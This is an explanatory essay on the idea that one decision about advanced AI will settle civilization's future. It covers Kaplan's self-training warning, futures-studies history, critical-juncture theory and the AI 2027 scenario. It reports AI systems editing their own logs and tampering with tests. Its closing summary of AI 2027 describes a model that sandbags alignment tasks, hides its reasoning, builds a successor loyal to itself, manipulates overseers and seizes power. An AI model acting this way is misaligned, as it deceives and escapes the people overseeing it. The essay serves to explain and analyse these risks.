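# Crossroads scenarios: the idea that one decision about advanced AI will settle civilization's future

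## What a crossroads scenario is and which decisions it involves

A crossroads scenario is an account of the future in which a choice made within a limited time sends civilization down one of several lasting paths. In the versions most debated today, the choice concerns machines that could match or surpass human intelligence. Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief scientist of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one such scenario in a Guardian interview that Storyboard18's *Today in AI* (2025) covered on 3 December 2025. Some time between 2027 and 2030, he expects, people will have to choose whether to let AI systems train themselves, which he called the "ultimate risk" (Landymore, *Anthropic's Chief Scientist Says We're Rapidly Approaching the Moment*). One path leads to AI that equals or exceeds the human intellect and brings scientific and medical advances. On the other, AI's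 power grows beyond anyone's control. Kaplan did not claim to know which would follow, saying "You don't know where you end up."

The decision is whether to let AI systems make large improvements to themselves with no person taking part. Developers already use large models to train smaller ones that perform nearly as well, but Kaplan is worried about this later step. People might lose control of the systems, and might not even know what the systems were doing. Kaplan is fairly optimistic about keeping AI in line with human interests but still calls this "an extremely high-stakes decision".

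### The four parts

A crossroads scenario requires someone who can choose, options that really differ, a decision window (the period in which the choice is still open and can still change the outcome), and an outcome that lasts. A scenario that lacks any of these is more ordinary. For example, one with a turning point that nobody chooses is just a forecast, and one in which the effects of the choice wear off describes a policy decision that the next government can reverse.

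The weakest part of Kaplan's version is its account of who decides. He says humanity must choose, but humanity has no procedure for making such a decision, so in practice somebody would have to make it on humanity's behalf. That may not be Anthropic. In February 2026, about two months after Kaplan said humanity must choose, the company dropped its central safety commitment, which was never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Kaplan explained that stopping alone would not help anyone (Fortune, 2026), which implies that one company could not make the choice for everyone. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, would leave the decision to "democratic governments", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

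Inside a laboratory, there is no sharp line between Kaplan's two options, letting AI train itself and not letting it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. People still choose which problems to work on, but Anthropic has begun to measure how well models could do that too. Its researchers collected 129 moments at which a colleague had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another Claude model judged the best model's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. At 127 moments where the human had made a strong move, the models did better only about 20% of the time. People still contribute,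 but a laboratory could plausibly drift into letting AI train itself so gradually that nobody could name the day it happened.

Kaplan's window for the decision runs from 2027 to 2030. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, sees a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. There may be less time to deliberate than these dates suggest. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI research to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. If the last century had moved at that speed, they write, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Human thought and institutions do not speed up along with technology, so each decision gets less deliberation.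 Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have produced a course "filled with far more risks".

In Kaplan's case, letting AI systems design their own successors may be irreversible if people lose control of them, but if humanity refuses in 2027, it can reconsider in 2028. A refusal settles little unless something enforces it, which helps explain why people who want to refuse tend to ask for an international ban.

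### The basic concepts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled humans. For example, one system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and learn an unfamiliar job the way a new employee does. Some researchers set a lower threshold. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, and says the first system to do so will already be superhuman at many of them.

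Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, does not qualify because it is superhuman only at Go. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar than beating the best individuals. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would need a tenth of the time or less. This is far beyond AGI, so a decision about one is not necessarily a decision about the other.

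Kaplan was talking about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026), who retells this history in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, considers the modern version still speculative. But a partial form is under way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI help with writing code. People were still directing that work, and how far the loop would run without them is an open question. Genewein and colleagues note that even fully automated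 research would have to wait for training runs and experiments, which take time, energy and money, and that recursive processes often level off.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Failures are easy to find. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, lists systems that have edited their own logs to hide what they did and tampered with the tests meant to assess them, sometimes without any human asking for anything like it.

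An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) therefore treats permanent disempowerment as a possible endpoint, alongside extinction and collapse. Even if nobody died, a world where everyone lives comfortably but no human ever again has a say in anything important could count as an existential catastrophe.

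Lock-in is a state of the world that, once reached, is very hard or impossible to leave. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a regime whose supporters are AI systems that never waver in their loyalty and can be copied unchanged. Existential catastrophes are locked in by definition, but people could also lock in something good or mediocre.

### Six decisions

"The decision about AI" could refer to at least six things, and Kaplan's is only one of them.

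The simplest decision is whether to build advanced AI at all. A statement signed by technologists, academics and religious figures calls for an international prohibition on superintelligence research until there is public approval and broad scientific consensus on safety, according to Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*. The prohibition would not cover most other AI.

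How fast to develop advanced AI is a separate decision. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Clark, whose newsletter reprints the statement, summarizes it as a request for the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The tools are for use if a slowdown becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Signing did not commit anyone to slowing down, and the signatories acknowledge that no laboratory can realistically do so alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

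Other decisions affect who will control advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that almost all power could end up with one country, one company or even one person. They suggest, among other remedies, spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping access to the best AI open to many parties.

Developers also decide what goals the systems get. Some of these choices have little to do with catastrophe. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that companies could train AI systems to say they prefer servitude, or to deny being sentient, whether or not that is true. Either would be commercially convenient. If some of those systems have morally relevant experiences, these early choices could affect their welfare for a long time.

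The decision Kaplan described is how much decision-making to hand over to AI systems. This is separate from whether to build them, since a laboratory could build very capable AI and still keep people in charge of every training run. According to Piper, however, OpenAI and Anthropic both plan for AIs to do most of the work of AI development, with people eventually reduced to reading the results of the AIs' experiments and reviewing their reports.

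The last decision is whether to keep the outcome reversible. A company can quickly withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, takes an afternoon but cannot be undone, because anyone may have a copy. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that others can then alter the model to get around its safeguards.

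### Decisive on one question, open on another

These decisions can be made separately, and much confusion about crossroads scenarios comes from treating them as one. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper partly to argue against a common "all or nothing" view that humanity either fails at alignment and loses everything, or succeeds and lets AI solve its other problems.

Their best counterexample is a dictator with an automated army. Dictators depend on soldiers and officials who might desert them. Suppose AI takes over those jobs and is perfectly aligned with the dictator's commands. Alignment has succeeded by the usual definition, since the AI does exactly what its user intends, but its obedience makes an uprising hopeless. The wrong decision about control might then last for centuries, even though the decision about goals was technically right.

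The question of how much to delegate to AI can also be settled without anyone deciding it. Even if many countries and firms have AI, all of it behaves as intended, and no one dominates, each firm and ministry still has a reason to hand over a little more work to systems that do it better than people, because its competitors are doing so. MacAskill and Moorhouse, drawing on work by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, call the possible result value erosion, in which people voluntarily give up influence in small steps until they have little left.

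A decision meant to set the pace of AI development can instead mostly determine who leads it. Anthropic observes that a single laboratory could pause at once, but that the main effect would be to change who the front-runner is. A pause that all the leading developers joined and could verify would settle the pace for a while, but it would leave questions of control and goals as open as before.

A prediction that the decisive moment will come in 2028 could refer to different decisions. Kaplan's crossroads is about delegation, whereas AI 2027, a widely read scenario published in 2025, branches on whether the leading company slows down. A forecast could be right about one of these decisions and wrong about the other.

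### Four answers

People who disagree about these questions mostly value the same things. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. The differences came mainly from forecasts and from beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and a prominent optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about how quickly capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, as they have before, while Yampolskiy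 thinks there will be no second chance. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, but an earlier project that put opposing experts through months of structured discussion had similar findings.

If LeCun is right about recovery, a crossroads scenario no longer has its fourth part, a lasting outcome. This is one reason the replies to Kaplan's question go beyond yes and no.

Some people think humanity should not build superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public consents. Some of them would also rule out fully autonomous self-improvement, which a physics professor called "the worst idea in the history of humanity" in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). Others would pace development, continuing under limits that rival developers accept and can check. A third group would build superintelligence soon, because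 delay would harm people alive now and a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. Others deny that there is a single decision point, either because AI may prove a "normal technology" with effects no larger than those of the internet, or because, as Genewein and colleagues suggest, it may bring a series of transformations, none of which settles the rest.

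## How futures studies has described turning points in civilization

Writers said civilization was at a crossroads decades before anyone had to decide whether AI should train itself. Many of them worked in futures studies, which explores how societies might develop, and they meant different things by a turning point. Some meant a new technology that forces people to choose a new kind of society. Others meant a deadline, or a period when institutions weaken and individual decisions have more effect than usual.

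### Richta: automation and the choice of a society

In 1966 the Czech philosopher Radovan Richta and about sixty other researchers published *Civilization at the Crossroads*. It was a sensation in Czechoslovakia and was translated into eleven languages over the next decade. Its subject was the "scientific and technological revolution", an idea Richta took from J. D. Bernal, a physicist and Marxist historian of science.

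Richta (1966), in the Czech paper *Povaha a souvislosti vědeckotechnické revoluce*, explained how the scientific and technological revolution differed from the industrial one. In the Industrial Revolution, machines took over the movements of the craftsman's hand one by one and left people to tend the machines. The tools changed, but the raw materials and the workforce's simple labour stayed much the same. In the new revolution, everything was changing together, including materials, energy sources and the place of people in production, and science was becoming a productive force in its own right.

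Richta expected automation to push people out of production in stages. First, sensors replace the operator, though someone still has to set up the machines. Then the sensors and controls join into a feedback system that adjusts itself, and people move to a control panel. Finally, a computer runs the whole process, and most of the workforce moves into research, design and preparation. Richta thought people could not compete with machines as simple labour, since a human body delivers barely 20 watts and takes about a tenth of a second to react, but that they remained far ahead in perception, creativity and the ability to improve themselves. He concluded that, past a certain point, using people as unskilled workers wastes their abilities and holds production back. He cited sulphuric acid plants already run by one or two people, but admitted that automation was only beginning, even in the most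 advanced countries.

The team hoped that people would then spend more time on science, education and play while computer systems tracked the economy's surpluses and shortages, Likavčan and Peters explain in an essay for Public Seminar. In 1968 some of the researchers debated this future on a television series, which suggested that machines would one day draw up state budgets and recommend marriage partners. The philosopher Miloslav Král, a member of the team, went further and predicted that machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence, become independent and reprogram itself, which is close to what worries Kaplan.

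The choice at Richta's crossroads was about both economic growth and the social system. Czechoslovakia had grown "extensively", by adding factories and workers, but in the early 1960s its output fell for the first time since the war. The alternative was "intensive" growth, which comes from knowledge and better methods. The English edition of *Civilization at the Crossroads* (1968) also considers the revolution in relation to both socialism and capitalism. Some Western readers concluded that automation was politically neutral and would bring the two systems together, but the book's defenders in Czechoslovakia expected automation to sharpen the differences until socialism won.

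According to the P2P Foundation's *Second Scientific Revolution as the Penetration of Science into All Forms*, the book also said that technical experts in laboratories and operations centres, and no longer miners and factory workers, would bring about the revolution. These experts had some influence, because the Communist Party adopted the scientific and technological revolution as official doctrine in 1966. Two years later, Soviet-led troops ended the reforms that the research had helped inspire, but automation kept spreading in both blocs.

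### Mesarovic and Pestel: the price of waiting

Unlike Richta, Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel more or less set a date by which people had to choose. Their *Mankind at the Turning Point* (1974) was the second report to the Club of Rome, an international group of scholars and public figures. The first, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), had treated the world as one system heading for collapse within 75 years. Mesarovic and Pestel divided the world into ten regions, each of which could face a different catastrophe at a different time.

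Mesarovic and Pestel's computer held about 100,000 relationships among population, farming, energy and trade, according to *Mankind at the turning point* (1975), the European Parliament's summary for its members. Users entered a decision, such as an aid programme starting in a given year, and the computer calculated what would follow, so they could run the same decision with different starting dates. Mesarovic and Pestel did not try to make it predict what governments would decide.

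One set of runs estimated the aid needed to narrow the income gap between rich and poor regions by 2025, to 3 to 1 for Latin America and 5 to 1 for South Asia and tropical Africa. Steady aid from 1975 onwards would cost $7.2 trillion in 1963 prices. If donors waited until 2000, reaching the same target would cost $10.7 trillion. Heavy aid between 1975 and 2000, with nothing afterwards, would cost less than $2.5 trillion, less than a quarter of the cost of waiting, because early investment has longer to produce growth that pays for further investment.

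Another set of runs tested what happens to population if developing countries bring births down to replacement level over 35 years. Their population eventually levels off at 6.3 billion if they start in 1975, and at 10.2 billion if they start in 1995. The delay matters so much because these populations were young. Even after families shrink to two children, the total keeps rising for about another 40 years as the large generation already born grows up and has children.

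At a turning point of this sort, delay leaves people with steadily worse options, but in the aid and population runs they can still choose in 1995. Mesarovic and Pestel also wrote that in another ten or twenty years it would be too late to prevent disaster, which these runs do not establish. Worsening options are a reason to hurry, but they don't show that people lose the ability to choose on any particular date.

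It is also unclear whether anyone could have taken the early option. The cheapest aid programme peaked at $250 billion a year, compared with about $640 billion for the output of the US economy in 1963, though donors would have been much richer by the time of the peak. Mesarovic and Pestel seriously doubted that rich countries would find the political will even for the steady programme.

Their forecasts for South Asia have not held up well. They calculated that about 500 million children would die of food-related causes by 2025 if the region could not import enough grain. They also thought that neither concentrating aid on agriculture nor a crash programme to reduce births would be enough to avert an unprecedented disaster there. South Asia still has a great deal of malnutrition, but it has had no famine on anything like that scale, and India has become the world's largest exporter of rice.

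### Branch Points: when choices carry further

The Global Scenario Group, which the Stockholm Environment Institute convened in 1995, gave a more careful account of why some moments matter more than others. In *Branch Points*, Gallopin, Hammond and colleagues (1997) asked how a growing world economy could be reconciled with a finite planet. They openly assumed that informed human choice can change the future in essential ways. Because this is a premise rather than a finding, the scenarios can't be used to prove that anyone is free to choose.

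A scenario in their sense is a story with a plot, not a forecast. It starts from the present and from driving forces such as population growth, technology and inequality. Visions of the future pull people towards some outcomes and away from others. The plot must also allow for what they call sideswipes, which are big surprises such as a world war, a pandemic or a "miracle" technology. They foresaw that computers would displace some mental work, as machines had displaced physical work, and they counted this among the driving forces, but they would presumably have classed superintelligence as a sideswipe.

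Gallopin and colleagues explain sudden change by the different speeds of social processes. Forms of government, economic systems and cultural preferences change slowly, while consumers respond to a price within days. The slow processes usually constrain the fast ones, but a society can become brittle as it grows more complex, and then something small and fast can push all of it into a different state. Gallopin and colleagues call this kind of unstable period a branch point. Institutions lose some of their control, and choices can spread in "a kind of social tsunami", often through a strong leader. Elsewhere the term usually just means the place in a scenario where one history divides into two or more, but they use it to make a claim about real societies, that people's decisions matter most when institutions are weakest.

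From the 1990s they trace three classes of future, each with two variants.

In Conventional Worlds, values and institutions stay roughly as they are. The Reference variant leaves problems to markets. The world economy grows from $20 trillion in 1990 to $95 trillion in 2050, and the population reaches about 10 billion. The ratio of average income in rich regions to that in poor regions falls from 20 to 15, but the gap in dollars triples, from $18,000 to $55,000 per person. Carbon dioxide emissions rise. In the Policy Reform variant, governments act together to reduce poverty and protect the environment without changing the basic economic model. Emissions are far lower than in the Reference variant, but carbon dioxide still accumulates. Gallopin and colleagues think the political will for so much intervention would be immensely hard to find in a world that runs on markets.

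Barbarization begins when the stresses of a Conventional World grow faster than markets and governments can handle. Rich countries cut aid, and the gap between rich and poor widens. Billions of young people see a way of life on their screens that they cannot have. Migration and small wars increase, and the rich start to regard the poor as a threat. If the powerful compete with each other, the result is Breakdown, in which economies and institutions collapse and population falls. Incomes become more equal, but only because everyone is poorer. If the powerful unite, they build a Fortress World, where elites live in protected enclaves and control everyone else by force.

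Neither variant has to be permanent. Breakdown might last many decades before societies recover. A Fortress World could also last for decades, but an uprising might topple it, especially if the elites fell out. MacAskill and Moorhouse's dictator with an automated army is more or less a Fortress World without this weakness, which is one reason lock-in plays a bigger part in the AI debate than it did in 1997.

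The third class is Great Transitions, in which people come to want different things. Eco-communalism is a patchwork of small, self-reliant communities, though Gallopin and colleagues say they found no plausible direct route to it from the present. The New Sustainability Paradigm keeps cities and industry but gives up ever-rising consumption. It becomes more likely as governments and businesses begin to fear unrest, environmental damage reaches dangerous thresholds, and many people, particularly the young, tire of consumerism. A worldwide movement forms, and at a critical moment it either keeps growing or is absorbed by the existing system, as the counterculture of the 1960s was. If it grows, countries agree on a "New Planetary Deal", in which the rich consume less and transfer wealth, while poorer countries slow their population growth and meet environmental targets.

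Hardly anything in these scenarios looks like a single decision. The slide into Barbarization consists of thousands of choices about aid budgets, border controls and investments, and most of the people making them would not know they were at a branch point. Gallopin and colleagues refuse to put probabilities on the outcomes, partly because these depend on choices that nobody has made yet. They advise pursuing Policy Reform first, since it lowers the risk of Barbarization and leaves a Great Transition possible later. This is an argument from option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

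### Four futures and four trajectories

Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, instead sorted the images of the future that people already had. He concluded that nearly all were versions of four generic futures. In continued growth, the official view of the future in most modern governments, the economy keeps expanding. Collapse is a breakdown caused by, for example, war, environmental damage or economic failure. In a disciplined society, people decide that growth is harmful or cannot last, and organise their lives around some other value, which might be ecological or religious. In transformation, technology, or sometimes a spiritual change, turns humanity into something quite new. Dator gives artificial intelligence as one possible cause.

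Dator asks people to treat the four futures as equally likely and to look for good and bad in each, even in collapse, which some would welcome as an escape from the rat race. The equal odds are a rule for discussion, not an estimate of probability. His scheme describes the futures a society might reach, but not the moment when it turns towards one of them, so it does not show that such a crossroads exists.

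*Global Futures Scenarios*, a literature survey by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, shows a similar pattern. It covers 124 scenarios and sorts most of them into four groups. Forty follow current trends, 37 describe sustainable development, 21 are optimistic about high technology and 20 are pessimistic. The level of technology rises in 85 of the 98 scenarios that describe it.

Most of these scenarios stop around 2100. In *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019), Seth Baum and colleagues consider the whole period in which civilization could exist. On a status quo trajectory, civilization stays broadly similar to today's into the distant future. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events seriously harm it. On a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course. On an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond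 Earth.

The four schemes line up roughly like this:

| Kind of future | Gallopin and colleagues | IPCC | Dator | *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much as now | Conventional Worlds | Current trends | Continued growth | Status quo |
| Much worse | Barbarization | Pessimistic | Collapse | Catastrophe |
| New values, less consumption | Great Transitions | Sustainable development | Discipline | (none) |
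| Radical new technology | (none) | High-tech optimist | Transformation | Technological transformation |
| Settlement beyond Earth | (none) | (none) | (none) | Astronomical |

The match is loose. For example, many of the IPCC's sustainable development scenarios still have economic growth and would fit Policy Reform better. But the first column does have a gap, because the Global Scenario Group had no class for a world transformed by technology, which is where most AI scenarios belong.

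Baum and colleagues conclude that the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future. The Sun is slowly brightening and will make Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, so civilization will eventually have to leave the planet, which would itself end the status quo, or die with it. Even a small chance of change would add up long before then. If the chance of leaving the status quo, for better or worse, were only 0.1% per century, the chance of never leaving it over a million years would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 1 in 22,000.

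This is a good argument, but it is easy to infer too much from it. It shows that civilization will probably change course at some time, but not when. Someone could accept it and still think that the next thousand years will be fairly uneventful. It also doesn't show that a human decision would cause the change, since an asteroid impact could cause it too.

### Critical junctures and how to test for one

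Political scientists have worked harder than futurists on how to recognise a turning point, mostly by studying past ones. They begin with path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make it harder to change course later. A standard illustration is an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and keeps repeating this. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it could settle at any value. The colour of the first draw changes the expected final share by 33 percentage points, while the colour of the hundredth changes it by about one.

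Institutions can work similarly. Once a country chooses a pension system, people plan their retirements around it, officials learn to run it, and anyone who gains from it will defend it. A system that was easy to replace at the start may be nearly impossible to replace forty years later.

In real history, unlike in the urn, the early moves are not always the decisive ones. In a 2007 article, Giovanni Capoccia and R. Daniel Kelemen define a critical juncture as a fairly short period in which actors' choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. "Short" is relative to how long the effects last. A juncture is more critical the more these choices shift the probability of the outcome, and the longer their effects last relative to the juncture itself.

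Under this definition, a juncture is critical for a particular institution, such as a constitution or a party system, so the same year can be decisive for one institution and uneventful for another. A period can also be critical without producing any change. If a government nearly falls and then recovers, the period still counts because the government could easily have fallen.

Capoccia and Kelemen recommend using counterfactual analysis, which means asking what else might have happened, to find out whether a different decision could have changed the outcome. The historian looks only at options that people at the time had and seriously considered. The historian then changes as little as possible, ideally one decision that nearly went differently, and works out the consequences from what is known about how such institutions behave. If every realistic alternative leads to much the same outcome,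 larger forces settled it and the choice did not matter much.

Richta's Czechoslovakia is a good test case. The reforms of the Prague Spring lasted from January to August 1968. Soviet leaders tried negotiation and hesitated for weeks over whether to invade, so they seriously considered holding back. Had they done so, the reformers might have stayed in power for some time. Instead the country had about 21 years of orthodox communist rule, some thirty times as long as the reforms had lasted. 1968 therefore looks like a critical juncture for Czechoslovakia's political institutions, but not for automation, since no decision in Prague or Moscow that year would have kept computers out of factories. Richta's crossroads was smaller than the title of the book suggests.

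### A turning point in every decade

The main criticism of this literature is that somebody always thinks the turning point is now. Richta thought so in the 1960s, and Mesarovic and Pestel did in the 1970s. The Brundtland Commission, a UN body, warned of "interlocking crises" in 1987, and the Global Scenario Group followed ten years later. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization no better than even odds of surviving the 21st century. In *Revolution 4.0 and Coronacrisis as a Civilizational Crossroads*, Džbánková and Sirůček (2021) returned to Richta's work and asked whether highly automated industry and the pandemic amounted to another crossroads. Kaplan's warning and scenarios such as AI 2027 are the latest examples.

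If people announce a turning point in every decade whatever is going on, their announcements are not evidence for or against one being near. The record of past announcements is a stronger reason to doubt particular ways of reasoning. Mesarovic and Pestel projected trends several decades ahead and got South Asia badly wrong, so a forecast that relies on the same method deserves less trust.

One reply is that a warning can prevent what it warns about. This must be true sometimes, but anyone making this argument has to show that the warning made the difference. The argument is weak for South Asian famine, because farmers there had begun planting high-yield wheat and rice in the 1960s, before *Mankind at the Turning Point* was published.

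Another reply is that these writers were all describing one long turn. Gallopin and colleagues compared the coming change to the rise of settled agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, which took generations or longer. Richta wrote of machines taking over routine labour, Král of machines that would go on to reprogram themselves, and Kaplan of machines that might soon do AI research. These could well be stages of a single process, since I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion dates from the same decade as Richta's book. But if the turn has already lasted sixty years, it is harder to argue that people must choose within the next three, unless one stage is much more decisive than the others. Whether our own time is the most influential of all, the "hinge of history", is a separate question.

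The strongest reply is that carrying on as before can also be a branch. Since 1997 the world has mostly followed a Conventional World scenario, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about 50% higher than they were then. The resulting warming will last for centuries, even though nobody noticed a dramatic moment of decision.

Any uneventful decade could then count as a missed turning point, a problem that Capoccia and Kelemen's test helps to avoid. Governments did have an alternative in 1997, when they negotiated binding limits on emissions in the Kyoto Protocol. But in July of that year the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. People considered a strict treaty that included the United States, but it did not come close to happening. Although a great deal depended on the outcome,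 1997 was probably not a critical juncture for such a treaty.

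## Scenarios of advanced AI that turn on one decision

Gallopin and colleagues describe a turning point made up of thousands of small choices. Writers about advanced AI have often presented it as a single question, and sometimes as a single vote. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis (1989) predicted that 21st-century politics would center on who or what was to be the dominant species, and he called for a world conference on the subject.

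### De Garis: a war over whether to build

In *The Artilect War* (2005), De Garis went on to forecast that people would fight over this question late in the century and that billions would die. An "artilect", or artificial intellect, is a machine with mental powers a trillion trillion times greater than a person's. That figure comes from comparing processing speeds. A brain has about 100 billion neurons with ten thousand connections each, signalling at up to ten bits a second, which makes 10¹⁶ bits per second. A handheld device that stored a bit on every atom, and could switch each one in a quadrillionth of a second, would reach about 10⁴⁰. This comparison covers only raw switching, and De Garis left it to neuroscience to turn switching into thought. He also expected one-bit-per-atom storage by about 2020, which was much too early.

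The Cosmists want to build artilects. They think human concerns look petty in a universe with a trillion trillion stars, and that creating a higher form of being is humanity's destiny, almost a religion for scientists. They also think nobody could stop it, because curiosity is part of human nature, the artificial brain industry will be the world's largest, and neither the Chinese nor the American military can risk letting the other get ahead.

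The Terrans oppose building artilects. They fear that artilects might come to see people as pests, and that machines designed by simulated evolution would be too complex to predict. They argue that Cosmists are risking everyone's lives, not only their own. Some people, the Cyborgs, would rather avoid the dispute by adding artilect parts to their own brains, but Terrans see an advanced Cyborg as just another artilect.

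The decision can only be made before artilects and Cyborgs become too strong to defeat. Terrans who know this have to strike first, and would kill millions of Cosmists to save billions of people. Cosmists can follow the same reasoning, so they arm themselves.

De Garis got his death toll by extending a graph of deaths in major wars from Napoleon's time through the two world wars, which is a weak basis for a forecast. His evidence for a divided humanity is that audiences at his talks split between 60/40 and 40/60 when he asked them to vote. He also noticed that most of them, like him, were torn, and people who are torn seem unlikely to kill each other by the billion. His argument about the deadline is stronger. If two sides both know that one of them will soon be unbeatable, each has a reason to attack early, even if both would prefer peace. And if the Cosmists are right that nobody can stop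 the technology, humanity has no choice about whether to build it.

### AI 2027: the road to the vote

In de Garis's scenario, all of humanity makes the decision. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, a committee makes it by a vote of six to four.

AI 2027 was written mainly by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, the forecaster Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, with part-time help from Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They finished the catastrophic ending first and thought it more likely. Lifland said on a podcast, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they added a hopeful ending partly because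 a single one might have made them look more certain than they were. The title uses the year they considered most likely for AGI, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up AI research. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster. China steals the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3 and runs 200,000 copies of it, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. This only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress, because experiments still need computing power. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

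Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain, the company that trained it. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part rewarded honesty, but outside a few checkable subjects, nobody could tell honest answers from those that only looked honest. The training therefore rewarded both. From Agent-3 onwards, the models reason in long strings of numbers, called "neuralese", which people cannot read. OpenBrain has asked Agent-4 to design its successor, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself.

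The safety team has three pieces of evidence. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do them badly. Probes of the model's internal activity keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover, though these probes also give false alarms. And experiments with models that the team made misaligned on purpose suggest that its methods would neither detect nor fix such a problem. The last finding means that Agent-4's good results on safety tests are very weak evidence that it is aligned, though it doesn't show that Agent-4 is misaligned. More of the same tests therefore can't give much reassurance to the people who have to decide.

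In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the New York Times. The public is furious, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. The CEO of the company that built Agent-4, pretending to be neutral, suggests continuing at almost full speed with extra training and monitoring.

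The people who vote are poorly placed to judge. In its summary of the story, the AI Futures Project notes that the company leaders and defence officials would lose a lot of power if they slowed down. The foreign governments have no representative on the committee, and the public, which mostly wants AI stopped, has no vote. If two members changed their minds, the result would be reversed.

### The two endings

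In the race ending, told by the AI Futures Project, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick retraining makes the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 around one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is superb at office politics and gives the committee evidence that it can be trusted. By December 2027, cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult it directly. In 2028 the American and Chinese militaries, each urged on by its own AI, waive regulations in special zones where robots build factories that build more robots. The next year the two countries make peace and replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which the AIs have secretly designed to serve themselves. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

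Lifland thinks a misaligned AI that took over would probably not take the last step of killing people, because keeping them alive would take very few of its resources and it might care about them slightly. But people would already have lost any say in their future, which is an existential catastrophe even if they survive.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate. Researchers question isolated copies about their past work, and the copies, unable to coordinate their answers, tell contradictory lies. Agent-4 had also largely worked out how to interpret an AI's internal workings and was hiding this. The committee could get this evidence for its decision only after voting to slow down. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

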